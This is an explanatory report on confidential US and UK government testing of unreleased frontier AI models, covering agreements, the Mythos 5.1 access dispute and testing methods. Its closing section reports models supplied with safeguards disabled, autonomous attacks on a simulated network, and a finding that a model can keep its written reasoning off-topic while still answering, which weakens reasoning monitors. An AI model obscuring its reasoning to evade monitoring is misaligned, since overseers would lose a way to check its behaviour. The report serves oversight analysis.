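# How far US and UK government testing of unreleased AI models amounts to confidential oversight

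## What are these arrangements, and what would count as oversight?

The US and UK governments test some of the most capable AI models before the public can use them. The company that trained a model gives government staff confidential access to it, and the staff test whether it has capabilities that affect national security, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a weapon. The public may not learn any of the results.

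The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK test unreleased AI models under voluntary agreements with the frontier developers. These are the handful of companies that build the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

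In the US, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI a safeguards-off model, a version with its refusals or misuse filters reduced or removed. If a model declines every question about hacking, testers learn very little about what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where the questions, methods or results are state secrets.

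NIST also mentioned that some of the 40 evaluations were of state-of-the-art models "that remain unreleased". An unreleased model is any model the public cannot yet use. Most of those that government testers hear about are presumably on their way to launch, and an outside evaluation at that stage is usually called a pre-deployment test. But a developer can also keep an internal-only model, which its own staff use to write code or run experiments, with no release planned or under way. The two kinds look identical from the outside, but internal-only models are harder to supervise because they never reach a launch, which is an obvious time to call in testers. NIST did not name the unreleased models or say whether their developers meant to release them, so we can't tell from the figure of 40 whether CAISI has tested any internal-only models.

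So government staff examine in private something powerful that the public cannot see. Democratic scrutiny of intelligence agencies sounds similar. Whether the two are similar in substance depends on what that scrutiny involves, and the statutes are a better guide to this than the general idea of oversight.

### How legislatures and judges watch the secret services

A spy agency cannot do its job if its files are open to everybody. The US and UK therefore rely on cleared oversight, in which a small number of trusted people see the secret work, answer to a public authority for how they scrutinise it, and cannot publish most of what they learn.

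In the United States, the central rule is section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. It requires the President to ensure that the Senate and House intelligence committees are kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The President must also ensure that the committees promptly learn of any illegal activity and what the agencies are doing to correct it. The executive must volunteer this information, so the committees do not have to guess what to ask for.

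Section 3091 limits an agency's ability to refuse information on grounds of secrecy. Nobody may treat the law as permission to withhold information merely because telling the committees would count as an unauthorised disclosure. The next section of the same title is less strict. Agency heads must keep the committees informed of activities and significant intelligence failures, but only so far as this is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters" (U.S. Code, 2014). The committees therefore have a strong right to information, though agencies have some room to argue about detail and timing.

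In March 2022 Congress added rules on controlled access programs, which are secret programmes with extra limits on who may know about them. An agency head must notify the committees and the congressional leadership before establishing one, or even a compartment within one. The Director of National Intelligence must brief them on every such programme at least twice a year. Each agency head must also submit an annual report listing all the compartments still active and all those that closed during the year. Congress therefore knows how many compartments there are, though it may never look closely at most of them.

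Congressional staff generally need a security clearance and must sign a non-disclosure agreement to see classified material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*. House members and employees take a secrecy oath, and Congress has special groups to receive highly sensitive information (Congressional Research Service, 2011).

The committees cannot veto an activity, because section 3091 explicitly allows an agency to begin one without their approval. They can, however, compel evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee's rules allow its chairman, its vice chairman or a member the chairman designates to issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents, though a formal investigation needs a request from at least five members. The committee reports to the full Senate and proposes legislation, and its founding resolution, reprinted in the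 U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, gives its purpose as "vigilant legislative oversight". The Appropriations Committees also receive the briefings on controlled access programs, so the people who write the budgets know about the programmes they fund.

Britain divides oversight of its intelligence agencies between a committee of politicians and a senior judge. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* gave the committee, called the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), its present form. Its nine members come from both Houses of Parliament. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, each House appoints its own, and no minister may serve. The committee oversees the spending, administration, policy and operations of the Security Service (MI5), the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

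When the ISC asks for information, the head of the agency must either provide it or tell the committee that the Secretary of State has decided against disclosure. The minister can refuse only on grounds recognised by the Act. The main ground is that the material would expose sources, methods, particular operations or a foreign government's information, and that national security requires keeping it even from the committee. The ISC therefore learns that a minister has refused even when it does not get the document. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014) counted access to "primary material held within the Agencies" among the gains from the Act. Access to operations is more restricted. Unless the agencies volunteer the information or the Prime Minister asks for an inquiry, the committee can consider a particular operation only if it has ended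 and the Prime Minister agrees that it is of significant national interest.

The Act gives the Prime Minister a role in choosing the ISC's members but sets no clearance test for them. With narrow exceptions, it lets them publish what they hear in private only through the committee's reports. The committee reports to Parliament at least once a year, after sending each report to the Prime Minister, who can require cuts to protect the agencies' work. The committee must then tell Parliament that material has been removed, and it can include that material in a separate report to the Prime Minister. It can take evidence on oath but cannot order an agency to stop what it is doing.

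Under the UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016), the Investigatory Powers Commissioner audits, inspects and investigates how public bodies use covert powers, including interception and the hacking of equipment. Since December 2022, the role has also included reviewing how GCHQ decides whether to disclose the technical vulnerabilities it knows about. The Commissioner must hold or have held high judicial office, and the Prime Minister can appoint only someone whom the Lord Chancellor and the heads of the three UK judiciaries jointly recommend. The term is three years, and early removal requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament, except in a few cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence.

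More than 600 public authorities can use powers of this kind, according to IPCO's own page *Investigatory Powers*, and up to 15 Judicial Commissioners help to oversee them. Before using the most intrusive powers, an authority must get approval from a Secretary of State and then from a Judicial Commissioner, as IPCO's *Judicial Commissioners reappointed* explains. Under this "double lock", a judge can refuse permission. None of the parliamentary or congressional committees has a comparable power.

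The Commissioner's right to information is also more direct than the ISC's. Under the sections headed *Reports and investigation and information powers*, anyone who holds or has held a post in a public authority must give a Judicial Commissioner whatever documents and information the Commissioner requires for their work, and must provide access to systems if an inspection requires it. The same duties apply to telecommunications and postal companies on which the Act can impose requirements. They must also report certain errors without being asked. A promise of confidentiality does not excuse anyone from these duties, since a disclosure to the Commissioner does not breach a duty of confidence, though data protection law still applies.

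The Commissioner also works under limits. Except when making decisions such as warrant approvals, a Judicial Commissioner must avoid jeopardising an operation or unduly impeding an intelligence service. The Commissioner reports every year to the Prime Minister, who must publish the report and lay it before Parliament but may leave out parts whose publication would do harm. The latest report listed in IPCO's *Annual Reports* dates from 16 December 2025. The ISC can refer a matter to the Commissioner, who must tell it whether an investigation will follow. The Prime Minister must then give the committee the parts of any resulting report that concern its work.

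### Why a bank examiner is the closer comparison

These examples are hard to apply to CAISI and AISI because the congressional committees, the ISC and the Commissioner oversee the state, whereas CAISI and AISI are part of the executive and test private firms' products. The telecoms companies covered by the British Act are a partial exception, but they come under the Commissioner because they help the state use its powers, which an AI developer building a model for its own purposes does not do.

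American bank supervision fits better. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, assigns examiners to work full time at the largest and most complex ones. Under its handbook, *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), the OCC periodically rotates the examiner in charge of each large bank, partly for objectivity, and expects examiners to make banks correct deficiencies before these affect the banks' condition. Most of what banks and examiners exchange is kept from the public as confidential supervisory information. Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* includes in this category examination reports, ratings, non-public enforcement actions and internal bank documents that discuss supervisory matters. A legal protection called the bank examination privilege covers such records, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and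 OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). The rules restrict banks as well as examiners, although regulators want to loosen them. In *Bulletin 2026-37* (2026), the OCC proposes wider exceptions to the rule that banks need prior approval to share the material. It would also drop its references to criminal referral for unauthorised disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*. In a joint statement that the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, circulated in 2026, the regulators undertook to tell a bank of any material data breach involving this information within 72 hours of discovery, unless the law prevents it.

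Bank examination is much closer to what happens when CAISI or AISI tests a model. In both cases, a public body examines a private company and keeps the commercially sensitive information it learns confidential. The important difference is that examination is compulsory for banks but voluntary for AI companies. Bank examiners also have established categories to assess, such as credit risk and liquidity, while people who test AI models still disagree about what to measure.

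Having examiners on the premises also has drawbacks. Comptroller Tom Curry asked a team of international regulators to review the OCC, and they recommended moving its resident examiners out of the biggest banks, as American Banker reported in *Examiners-in-Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. An examiner who spends years among the same bankers will know the bank very well, but may come to see it much as they do. The same could happen to an outside evaluator who works in an AI developer's office.

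Bank examination is the model for how a government might examine a developer, but intelligence oversight is still a useful model for how others might oversee the government. If the testing of AI models is secret, somebody has to check the testers. That need has grown since June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 gave the Director of the National Security Agency the final decision on which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

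### Seven questions

Whether an arrangement counts as oversight depends on what the examiners can demand, how long they stay, whom they tell and what happens if they find something bad. Confidentiality can't be the test, because every arrangement described above is confidential. A company that shows a model to a few officials as a favour keeps the matter as quiet as a bank under examination does.

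The seven questions below make that checkable. The list is this reference's own, not set by any statute or agency, and someone else might reasonably divide the subject differently. An arrangement can count as oversight without doing well on every question. The congressional committees would do badly on the last, and a minister's veto would count against the ISC on the first.

1. Legal right to information. Can the government require a developer to hand over a model and the documents that go with it, or can it only ask? While relations are good, a cooperative company may provide just as much as a company under a legal duty. The difference shows when the company would rather not.

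2. Reach to every model. Does scrutiny extend to all of a developer's most capable models, including internal-only ones, or just to those the developer puts forward? Part of this is whether anyone outside the company has a complete list, as Congress has for the compartments of controlled access programs. Testers cannot ask for a model they have never heard of.

3. Depth of access. What do the testers have in front of them? It might be an ordinary chat window, or a safeguards-off model, or the company's own records of how the model behaves at work. It also matters which checkpoint they have, meaning which saved version from the model's training, since the released version may differ from it. And a week with a model is not the same as two months.

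4. Continuity. Does anyone keep watching once the test is over? A developer may train the model further, connect it to new tools or set thousands of copies to work together. The equivalent of a resident bank examiner would be an embedded evaluator, an outsider with standing access inside the developer.

5. Independence. Could the testers deliver an unwelcome finding without losing their access, their budget or their jobs? They need some distance from the developer, and also from ministers or officials who may want the industry to do well. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's protection against early removal is the sort of safeguard to look for.

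6. Reporting to an accountable body. Who outside the executive gets to read the results, and does that body answer to the public? Even a heavily cut report has some value if, like the ISC's, it has to carry a notice that cuts exist.

7. Power to act. Suppose a test turns up a serious danger. Can anybody delay the release, restrict the model's use inside the company or order a repair? The answers could range from nothing beyond a private warning, through the corrections that the OCC demands of banks, to a refusal in advance of the kind a British judge can give under the double lock.

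## What have the developers agreed to, and can they refuse access?

Frontier developers have been promising governments early access to their models since 2023. The promises have become more formal, but they remain voluntary in both countries, so a developer can refuse. Very little of what the companies signed is public. In September 2026 AISI did not get access to a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and it soon emerged that the White House wanted American testers to test it first.

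### The pledges of 2023

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British Prime Minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. "Early" suggests access before a model's launch, but "priority" could just mean being among the first to get access afterwards.

Sunak then hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the second day, a group of governments, including the US and the UK, agreed with the leading developers that governments should help to test new models before and after release. The plan had no legal force or timetable, and it did not define which models counted. The UK launched AISI at the same time. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2023), opens by comparing the release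 of ChatGPT to Sputnik, a surprise that showed how fast the technology was moving.

Companies were slow to act on these promises. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that they wanted to know more about AISI's tests, including how long they would take and how the feedback would work. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let AISI test a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate tester in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

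Some of the difficulty was practical. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so when a tester asks for a month with the finished version, it may not exist yet. But the pledges included no agreed deadline, so AISI could not use them to tell practical problems from reluctance.

In June 2024 Anthropic said it had given AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before release. AISI shared its test results with its American counterpart under an agreement the two governments had signed in April.

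### A legal duty to report, while it lasted

The US briefly made some reporting compulsory. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a powerful general model that could threaten national security. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the President powers over industry for national defence.

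A company had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response.

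Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies also had to report acquiring very large computing clusters.

The order's reporting duty began with training and did not depend on a launch, so it would have covered a sufficiently large model used only inside the company. None of the later agreements has clearly matched that. However, officials would only have learned the results of a company's own tests, because the duty did not give them access to the model to run their own.

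The White House said in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel reports from developers. In September the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A narrower federal duty may now be replacing the one in the 2023 order. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The government would learn about a model after something had gone wrong, whereas the 2023 order covered models still in training.

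### Memoranda of understanding

The voluntary arrangements lasted longer than the compulsory one. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding under which it would receive "major new models" before and after public release. The institute would also research ways to measure and reduce risks jointly with the companies, and would work with the UK's AISI to suggest safety improvements to them. By the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch.

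A memorandum of understanding usually records what both sides intend to do. It is more specific than a speech at a summit, and a company that ignored one would be expected to explain why, but normally neither side could enforce it in court.

Britain's best-known memoranda with AI developers focus less on access than one might expect. In February 2025, on the day it renamed AISI, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described the agreement's subject as "AI opportunities to help grow the economy". OpenAI signed a similar memorandum that July. The AI Security Institute's home page also advertises a memorandum with Google DeepMind, which it describes as a research agreement. The government published the Anthropic and OpenAI texts, but neither AISI nor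 the companies appear to have published the detailed terms on which AISI receives unreleased models.

AISI's own legal position is weak too. It is a directorate of a government department, with no Act of Parliament of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share models, and that only legislation could change this. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records two replies to parliamentary questions about AISI's powers. In July 2025, an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That October, Baroness Lloyd answered a Lords question about binding regulatory functions by describing AISI's commitment to scientific research on the most serious risks.

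Regulating AI where it is used makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic tool or a bank's lending software, where a regulator already knows the setting, but it doesn't help much with a model used only inside the company that developed it.

### What NIST said the 2026 agreements cover

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced US testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major US frontier developer now took part, but the five do not include Meta, which also trains large models.

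NIST's announcement mostly describes what the agreements make possible. They "enable government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available", along with assessment after release and other research. News reports described a firmer commitment. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story, reports that the companies agreed to hand over new models before deploying them. Under an agreement that enables evaluation, a company could still choose which models to send, which it could not do if it had agreed to hand over every new model.

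NIST listed three purposes for the agreements: sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements", and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition in AI. The word "voluntary" implies that the developer decides whether to fix what CAISI finds. The third purpose is more about keeping the government informed about the industry and America's position relative to other countries than about supervising anyone.

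NIST also described a practice, not a requirement, when it said that developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards turned off. Presumably they sometimes don't, and the announcement includes no commitment to supply them. The clauses on other agencies and on classified testing are just as permissive, saying that outside evaluators "may participate" and that the agreements "support" classified work.

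The agreements were drafted with "the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". This could be a strength, because a rigid list of tests from 2024 would be of little use by now, but it could equally mean that the parties left the hard questions for later.

NIST also said that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, research and best practice on "commercial AI systems". That phrase describes CAISI's role and may not limit the agreements. If it does, they might not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

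The announcement does not say how many days CAISI gets with a model, which models a company must offer, or what happens if a developer changes a model after the test. It mentions no penalty for refusing access. NIST may have settled some of these points in the agreements themselves, but readers cannot tell from the announcement.

Companies can refuse to sign, but testing helps them find weaknesses before launch and repair them before customers or criminals find them. CAISI can bring in government experts whom a private firm could not easily hire. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit pre-deployment tests by Britain's AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

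The companies were also under pressure to agree. According to Tom's Hardware, news reports the day before the May announcement said that the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. A company might reasonably have preferred an agreement it had helped to write. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk in March after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still unresolved in May, but Anthropic renegotiated its deal with CAISI anyway. The testing relationship survived a serious dispute, although a company in that position may also have felt it could not risk another.

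### Missing text and a missing statute

By 11 May, six days after publishing the announcement, the Commerce Department had removed the details from its website. Visitors who followed the old link first saw a message that the page could not be found, and were later redirected to CAISI's own site, CNA reported. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions, and the reason for the removal was not clear.

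With the removal, the government for a time withdrew its main public description of agreements whose full text outsiders already could not read. This does not show that anybody cancelled the agreements. Copies of at least the opening of the announcement survive because NIST had also emailed it as a bulletin.

NIST calls the 2026 documents "agreements". Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether they are memoranda like those of 2024 or some other kind of contract. They may well be a mixture, since a company would probably want enforceable rules on how officials protect its trade secrets, even if its own promise of access were not binding. The voluntary framework for testing frontier models that the White House finalised in August 2026 is similarly unclear, because the administration has not released it publicly, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains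 hidden*.

No statute establishes CAISI. The executive created it as a unit within NIST, a permanent agency with powers from Congress, and can reorganise it. Tom's Hardware reported in May that CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing, and that Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. A company that signs an agreement is therefore promising access to an office that a future Commerce Secretary could merge or close. The executive has already renamed it again. In November 2026, La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report, gave the new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and said it had no permanent leader.

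### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But that same month the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that in effect barred foreign users from both.

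Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September and offered it only to approved partners. AISI did not get access. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, and similar organisations in the US did have access. The article followed a Financial Times report that British officials were worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

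Anthropic gave a partial explanation when it launched the model. It said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It added that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. So the government already had some part in deciding who got access to the model.

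Meanwhile, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee was having trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. It had asked in July to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI and the future of work. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had not confirmed the request until that week and had then proposed a date when members would be away. Byrne (2026) wrote in his letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The letter did not mention Mythos 5.1.

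De Zoete also wrote to the committee that month. He acknowledged that AISI did not have the model, and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had it. He also said that AISI kept strong relationships with all the frontier developers and still saw some of the world's most capable models before release. His example was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested before its launch at the start of September. He said these relationships let AISI test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

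That is a fair defence of part of AISI's work. If the leading companies are roughly level, a government can learn a good deal about what the other companies' models can probably do by closely testing one new model. The defence is weaker for judging whether a particular model is safe to use. Two models with similar skills can have different safeguards and behave differently when left to work alone, so AISI could not learn how Mythos 5.1 behaved by testing GPT-6 Astra.

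On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* noted that Politico had two unnamed sources, one of them a senior US administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

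The unnamed official's explanation was that the administration wanted to examine each model and make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared it with America's partners. A model that is good at finding software flaws may find them in American networks, and the government would like to patch those before more people have the model. That is a sensible reason to delay AISI's access, but not to exclude it indefinitely.

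The official also said that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's recent record, unless the policy had always let the British have a model once the Americans had finished with it. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and the minister in the Lords had described early access to Mythos and Fable. US agencies may have reviewed all of these models first. Or the official may have been presenting a new policy as an old one. Bloomberg seems to have seen it that way, since its report called the request a change.

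British ministers avoided a public argument. Officials played down the effect of the request, and the government said that AISI continued to work closely with the US and with leading companies "including OpenAI and Anthropic". After the Mythos 5.1 story, the Cabinet Office had cited the GPT-6 Astra test as evidence that cooperation was working. The government did not say in either statement whether the US had the right to decide the order in which governments saw a model.

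It is also unclear how much AISI lost. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. AISI could presumably use the public versions of those models like any customer. It stood to lose access before launch, when a company can still fix problems easily, and access to any version with its safeguards turned off. Anthropic appears to have followed the request, at least in the case of Mythos 5.1. There is less evidence of what OpenAI did, and the company declined to comment to Bloomberg.

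It is also uncertain whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the reason, and the company's remark about coordinating with the government supports this explanation. But Politico's report came more than three weeks after the launch, and the published accounts do not date the request.

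As far as anyone has reported, the White House made a request, not a legal order. The companies therefore had voluntary relationships with both AISI and their own government, and could not fully honour both. The US government had restricted exports of Anthropic's models only three months earlier. An American developer can refuse AISI with some damage to its reputation, but refusing the White House could harm it much more.

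### The reversal, and what has happened since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and that American developers could again share new models with AISI before release without displeasing the administration. A Reuters story in the Straits Times said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions about it. The first public evidence for the reversal, as for the request, was a newspaper report.

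Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is exactly the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, so the figure probably reflects when journalists found out more than how long AISI lacked access. Forty days had passed since Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.

Narayan, speaking for the British government, confirmed the next day that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The only model he named is Google's, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement did not show that either company had resumed sharing. The government did not list the other models, and ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan cautioned that a country that relies on someone else's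 technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

There is better evidence for OpenAI from 1 December, when AISI published tests in which GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the testers had both models with their safeguards disabled. AISI would ordinarily need the developer's help for that, so OpenAI seems to have been cooperating closely again, if it ever stopped. It is not clear whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI said it planned to run the same test on other companies' models, but it's not known whether Mythos 5.1 will be one of them.

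Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. They want it to do more work that depends less on developers' goodwill, such as supporting British firms that check AI systems and researching ways to verify what AI agents have done. This would make AISI less vulnerable to another refusal, but it would not give it access to the models it had been refused. A British law might not secure that access either. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone there.

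## What do government testers do with an unreleased model?

When a developer grants access, government staff mostly send the model tasks over a network connection and record what it does. The model usually stays on the company's computers. AISI has published more about its methods than CAISI has, so this section mainly describes the British procedure.

AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model in the middle of that month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026).

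### One test from start to finish

AISI spent five months preparing for those four days. With SpecterOps, an American security company, it built Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a way into its earlier simulations, but not into this one. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on defending networks, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, Diario TI reported.

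AISI tries to have everything ready before a model arrives, because the developer may be about to launch it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the procedure. Before connecting to the model, staff write down the methods, the scoring rules and a draft of the results report, and research directors and outside advisers comment on them. Scientists call this preregistration, and they normally use it to stop themselves changing the question after seeing the results. AISI also gives each main developer and each pre-release test its own code name, and restricts the work to people on a named list.

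The developer then supplies a checkpoint, which may differ from the model it releases. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that the released GPT-6.2 Astra had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking help than the version AISI tested. OpenAI could have changed only the filters around the model, or it could also have trained the model further. In 2024 AISI was considering testing mostly "proxy" models, which resemble the final model and are available earlier. It admitted that nobody had worked out how similar a proxy needs to be.

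In 2024, AISI asked developers for both the version of each model they intended to release and a "helpful only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It also wanted to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to train the model further through the developer's systems. It did not ask for the weights. AISI wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests. Logging is a concern only because the test questions pass through the developer's computers, and a developer that kept them could train its next model on them.

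"Safeguards off" can mean that a developer supplies a model without trained refusals, or that it leaves the refusals in place and switches off the classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. AISI ran Zero Energy offline with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled, and monitored the models separately to keep them within the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (2026).

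Breaking into a simulated network is one of several kinds of test. The quickest are sets of questions, with the answers marked by another AI model using rules written by experts. In agent tasks, testers give the model software tools and let it work alone over many steps, often to find a piece of data hidden in a computer system. Experts in biology or hacking also question the model themselves. The slowest method is a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Uplift studies come closest to showing whether the model would make a real criminal more dangerous, but AISI says they take too long to run for every risk.

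In 2024, AISI planned to arrange these methods in three tiers, which it called its "ideal end state". The automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result would lead to another one or two weeks of hands-on work, and a large jump in capability would lead to several more weeks of work with experts. Going through all three tiers could therefore take a month or more, and few developers with a finished model are likely to want to wait that long.

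For Zero Energy, AISI gave GPT-6.2 Astra an attacker's workstation but no login details, and told it to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, Help Net Security reported. AISI also ran the older GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours. Only two runs of that length fit back to back in four days, so a short testing window limits how many long tasks testers can try unless they run them in parallel.

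Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, which AISI aims to do before launch, while the developer can still act. In 2024 AISI was still working out how much to tell developers, who need enough detail to fix a problem but could prepare for the next test if they knew the whole method. It also had not settled how to share findings that touch on national security. With GPT-6.2 Astra, only days passed between the last run and the launch, which may be enough time to adjust a filter but is very little to retrain a model. The Prime Minister received the findings before AISI published them on 1 December, according to TRT Haber.

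### What each kind of access can show

A tester who can only send queries can still prove that a model has an ability. If the model breaks into the simulated network, it has that ability, at least in that setting. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on capability. A failure proves much less, because the testers may have written poor instructions, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. AISI reported in 2026 that models scored differently when it let them use more computing power. This is why a test can justify alarm more easily than reassurance, and why AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for it to certify any system as safe.

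Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Testers who can read it may learn why a model did something and whether it suspected a test. OpenAI measured how much this helps by asking a second model to judge what the first had done. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports that judges that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the actions.

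But the reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI told its models to write their reasoning in particular ways, such as without certain words. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of medium-length cases, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Its reasoning described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, and it then answered correctly. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide reasoning it needed for a hard problem. So testers can still learn from what a model writes when the task is difficult, but blank or harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

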